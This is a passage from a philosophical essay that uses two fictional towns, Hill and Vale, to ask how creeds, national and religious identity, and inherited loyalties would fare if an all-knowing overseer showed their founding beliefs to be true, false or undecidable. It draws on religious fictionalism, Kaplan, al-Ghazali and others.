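Children may be an exception. Jørgensen (2015), in *The history we need*, looks at a Danish curriculum meant to strengthen pupils' sense of Danishness, and suggests that Miller could answer Abizadeh where the citizens are still growing up. This seems right up to a point. A seven-year-old in Hill needs a simple story before she can follow a complicated one, but the simple story should be one she can look back on at fifteen without feeling tricked.

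Knowledge would do the most damage to boastful patriotism. The philosopher Simon Keller thinks patriots are often in "bad faith", because they want to believe their country is especially good and avoid noticing how selectively they judge the evidence. People who understood their own minds could hardly keep deceiving themselves this way, but they could still love a country they thought was about average.

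### When a creed proves true

An overseer could easily find out whether there are bones under a shrine, but it might have much more trouble finding out whether God sent a prophet. A religion usually makes claims of both sorts, so the overseer could confirm the religion's history and still not know whether its claims about God are true.

Suppose first that everybody knows Hill is right about everything, including that the bones are there and that the prophet spoke for God. Hill's creed is then worth more than ever, but it no longer distinguishes Hill from anyone else, so Hill would lose much of what made it a separate people. People from Vale would arrive as fellow believers, and might point out that hearing the truth first doesn't give Hill a greater claim to it.

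Certainty might also change what it is like to believe. Immanuel Kant thought that if God and eternity stood constantly before our eyes, most people would obey the moral law out of fear, and nobody would obey it out of duty. Thomas Aquinas held that nobody can have faith in something he plainly sees, so the blessed in heaven, who see God, no longer need faith. He considered this a great improvement. Most believers would presumably agree with him, even if they may miss the struggle, because they have spent their lives hoping that their beliefs were true.

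### When a creed proves false

Believers often respond to a failed claim by reinterpreting it. In 1844 thousands of Americans waited for Christ to return on October 22. When he didn't, some of them concluded that the date was right but that Christ had begun a new work in heaven that day, a claim that no observation could disprove. Their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. An overseer's discoveries might lead believers in many other creeds to adopt claims that nobody can check.

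Other believers have ruled out keeping up a religion's practices for the sake of company once its founding beliefs are known to be false. The apostle Paul told the Christians of Corinth that if Christ had not risen, their faith was futile and they were the most pitiable of all people.

Jewish thinkers have disagreed about what would be left. Rabbi Mordecai Kaplan, who taught in New York for much of the twentieth century, gave up belief in a supernatural God. He regarded Judaism as the civilization of a people, with its own language, law, music and food, and thought it well worth continuing on those terms. He also removed from his prayer book the claim that God had chosen the Jews, and a group of Orthodox rabbis excommunicated him for it in 1945.

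Abraham, who thinks that identity is only a psychological fact, gives much less weight to peoplehood. A questioner suggested to him that differences between nations have value, because the ancient rabbis had linked the seventy bulls sacrificed at the festival of Sukkot to the seventy nations of the world. Abraham saw no hint of this in the link, and said that nobody has to be a slave to the identity of the group he was born into. On his view, a Jew who learned that the religion was false might still feel Jewish, but the feeling would give him no reason to pass it on, whereas Kaplan would have told him to teach his children Hebrew.

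#### Practising without believing

Some philosophers think a person can reject a religion's claims and go on practising it. In *Religious Fictionalism*, Malcolm (2018) defines this position as the view that people may legitimately affirm religious sentences and take part in religious practices, in public and in private, without believing what the sentences say. Hermeneutic fictionalists think religious people already do this, while revolutionary fictionalists think they don't, but that people could start.

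The obvious objection to professing a creed you know is false is that it's dishonest. Someone who stands up in church and says "I believe in God" seems to be telling the others that he does. Scott and Malcolm, in *Religious fictionalism*, say that revolutionary fictionalists therefore need to explain why they aren't recommending deceit. The objection is much weaker if everybody in Hill knows that the creed is false, because they would no more think the speaker was lying than a theater audience thinks the actors are. Palmqvist (2022), in *Pretending to be a believer*, argues that the fictionalist has to do something like play a role-playing game in which his character is a believer.

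It isn't clear that anyone does this. The reply *On behalf of Pascal* describes a subway conversation with the philosopher Robin Le Poidevin, who writes about fictionalism, in which its author admitted never having seen a religious fictionalist "in the wild". The best candidate was Don Cupitt, an Anglican priest who wrote that he still prayed and loved God while fully acknowledging that no God exists. But Cupitt may have meant that religious words express an attitude to life, which is different from pretending.

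Fictionalists often appeal to religion's moral benefits. *Is the Pope Catholic?* raises the worry that if acting like a believer makes people kinder, they may have a moral reason to set aside their doubts and really believe. It then discusses Christopher Jay's Kant-inspired argument that accepting God without believing in him is morally better than believing. An overseer's proof that the religion is false would remove the worry, because people can't decide to believe something they know to be false. But the moral benefits might not survive the proof. A man who feeds strangers because he thinks God is watching may feed fewer of them once he is only pretending to believe it.

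*Can Atheists Play Along?* (Ellis and Bagheri Noaparast, 2025) uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's ideas to challenge atheists who hope to get religion's benefits this way. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone who kisses a picture of the person he loves doesn't believe the kiss will affect her. He isn't pretending to believe it, either. Much of what people do in Hill could be like this. A widow who lights a candle on the anniversary of her husband's death may need no theory about where he is, and so no fiction to replace it.

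A believer can grant all of this and reply that what remains is no longer the faith. The Catholic novelist Flannery O'Connor once heard another writer at a dinner call the Eucharist a symbol, and a pretty good one. She answered, "Well, if it's a symbol, to hell with it." To a believer, the sacrament matters because Christ is present in it, so people who only act as if he were present are doing something different, not a weaker version of the same thing.

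The believer seems to be right about this. Under the creed, a Hill mother who had buried a child could believe that she would see him again. The fictionalist can offer her the same words, sung by the same neighbours, and the singing may help a little, but she now knows that she won't see him. Prayers for rain have the same problem. The practices that keep their value are mainly those that did people good while they were doing them, such as resting together one day a week. These can be worth a lot, and people who came mostly for the company may hardly notice the difference, but those who came for God have lost nearly everything.

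### When nobody can tell

An overseer might investigate a religion's central claims and be unable to determine whether they are true. Believers would then be in roughly the same position as now, and perhaps a slightly better one, since nobody could truthfully tell them that smarter minds had refuted their religion.

The philosopher William Alston thought that faith doesn't always require belief. A general who can't find out where the enemy is may have to plan the battle around the most likely guess, without being at all sure it's true. A religious person can commit herself to a creed in the same way. Her commitment is sincere, because she thinks the creed may well be true and she will have been wrong if it isn't. The mother in Hill could honestly hope to see her son again.

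How much she could reasonably hope would depend on the odds the overseer gave her. She could plan her life around a one-in-three chance without seeming foolish, but at one in a million her position would be much closer to the fictionalist's. An identity based on an open question is also harder to use as a justification for controlling other people, so Hill would struggle to justify keeping Vale out of the shrine.

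### The accident of birth

Many attachments, such as those to a dialect or a kind of bread, don't rest on a founding belief. But people in Hill can work out that they would have loved Vale's bread if they had grown up two miles to the east, and some may find this unsettling.

The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, noticed as a young man that Christian children grew up Christian, Jewish children Jewish and Muslim children Muslim. This shook his trust in the beliefs he had learned from his parents and teachers. After a period of severe doubt, he emerged a Muslim who thought he now had better grounds for his faith.

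*Theism, Wednesday, and Not Being Adopted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sympathetic to inherited belief. It describes Wednesday, a girl not yet born, whose Mormon parents will raise her in Provo, Utah. She will believe in the Mormon church because honest, intelligent people who love her say it's true. The post's writer believes "I'm not adopted" on much the same grounds. If Wednesday gave up her religion, she would strain her relationships with nearly everyone she knew and gain only being right. Some people never have to choose between the truth and their friends, which the post attributes to luck rather than cleverness.

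The comparison explains why Wednesday isn't stupid to believe, but it doesn't show that she has good evidence. Parents know firsthand whether they adopted a child. Wednesday's parents think they know about their church through prayer, but honest parents elsewhere pray just as hard and reach other conclusions. When she learns this, she should become less confident.

The problem also arises outside religion. Cohen, the philosopher who defended keeping existing things, chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, and came to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that most people at Oxford accepted and most at Harvard rejected. He was fairly sure he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, and it should disturb anyone whose opinions would have been different if they had studied elsewhere.

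Cohen had a reason to worry because he thought Harvard was wrong, but a Hill man can love Hill bread without thinking Vale is wrong about anything. His love doesn't rest on evidence, so he has no evidence that could have come from an unreliable source. Learning about the accident should make him less inclined to sneer at Vale's bread, but it should change little else.

Love of one's family works the same way. Almost anyone would have loved a different mother if they had been switched at birth, but hardly anyone loves their mother less for realizing this. In 2004, two French families learned that a clinic had swapped their daughters ten years earlier. Each family had been wrong about whose child it was raising, which is about as basic a founding belief as a family can have. Both kept the girls they had raised, because their ten years together mattered more to them than descent.

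Critics of national loyalty reply that a nation isn't a family, and that where a person was born is morally arbitrary. Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, answers that calling it arbitrary begs the question. The word can mean that nobody did anything to deserve being born in Hill, which is true, or that being from Hill shouldn't affect how people treat one another, which is the point in dispute. But an argument for national loyalty is still missing, and it would have to rest on what a nation's people have actually done for each other.

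### Outgrowing a loyalty

A person might also stop caring about his group without finding any mistake in it. After living a long time and learning a great deal, he may find its matches against rivals a bit silly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein called nationalism an infantile disease, "the measles of mankind", which suggests that people will outgrow it.

John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. One can apply this idea to adults who have come to understand much more, since they have lived both with the old loyalty and without it. If nearly all of them give it up and none want it back, they seem to have judged it to be worth little, even though it suited them when they knew less.

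A defender of the loyalty can question the judgment of people who have outgrown it. An adult who finds a rattle dull has forgotten how thrilling it was, and the baby wasn't wrong to be thrilled. People also tend to approve of the outlook they now have. Someone who has outgrown Hill is glad that he has, but a worldly man who moved to Hill at fifty and came to love it would be just as glad, and their reactions can't both be evidence of what Hill is worth. We learn more from why the first man outgrew it. If he gave up the songs because he saw a child from Vale crying, he learned something about the songs. If he found something that gave him the same companionship and more, the old loyalty was good and the new one is better. If his feelings merely cooled, he may have lost the ability to enjoy something without learning anything about it.

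Clever adolescents can be wrong about what being grown up looks like. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis said that on becoming a man he had put away childish things, "including the fear of childishness and the desire to be very grown up". Einstein himself never outgrew his Jewish identity. When he turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952, he said that his relationship to the Jewish people had become his strongest human bond. But he connected that bond with their precarious position, so we can't infer from his case whether he would have felt the same in a world where nobody could threaten them.

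The change may be a loss even if it is also an improvement. A woman in Hill may expect that another century of learning will make her find the town quaint. She can reasonably be sad about that now, even though she also expects to be happy then. That possible loss gives an overseer a reason to let people learn at their own pace, but hardly a reason to keep them ignorant, since she might well choose to know.

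### What would be left on the ridge

Suppose the overseer has answered every question the two towns asked. Nothing has ever been under the shrine, because the prophet drowned at sea. The forty pilgrims came from both towns, as did the men who killed them in a quarrel over a debt. God's existence remains undecided.

**The creed** would survive only in part. Hill could no longer teach that it guards the prophet's bones, and Vale could no longer teach that he rose to heaven from the ridge. Both towns could still worship God, who may exist. If the prophet told people to feed strangers, that would still be good advice, regardless of who gave it or where he died. Some people would stop coming to services, and some would stay for the singing. The devout would feel the loss most, and it would be unkind to offer them the singing as consolation.

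Neither town could still cite the massacre as proof that it was the innocent one. But forty people did die, and both towns can truthfully mourn them. Renan thought that shared mourning binds people more closely than shared triumphs, so the day of the massacre could become the first event the towns commemorate together. The facts could easily have been different. If men from Vale had done all the killing, Hill's grievance would have rested on fact, and Hill would have had a good claim to an acknowledgement even two hundred years later.

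The shrine would be a small building with no one buried in it, but people might still visit. Thousands write to Juliet in Verona every year, and volunteers answer the letters, though most of the writers presumably know she is a character in a play. People would have more reason to visit the shrine than to write to Juliet, because real pilgrims went there for centuries. But no group tries to keep another away from Juliet. Without the bones or the ascension to believe in, neither town would have much reason to lock the shrine's gate, and fewer people would visit.

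The match would not need to change, because it never depended on what happened to the prophet. The songs about the forty dead would be harder to sing, because each side would be accusing its own great-great-grandfathers as well as the other side's. Somebody would have to write new songs, probably about the match itself.
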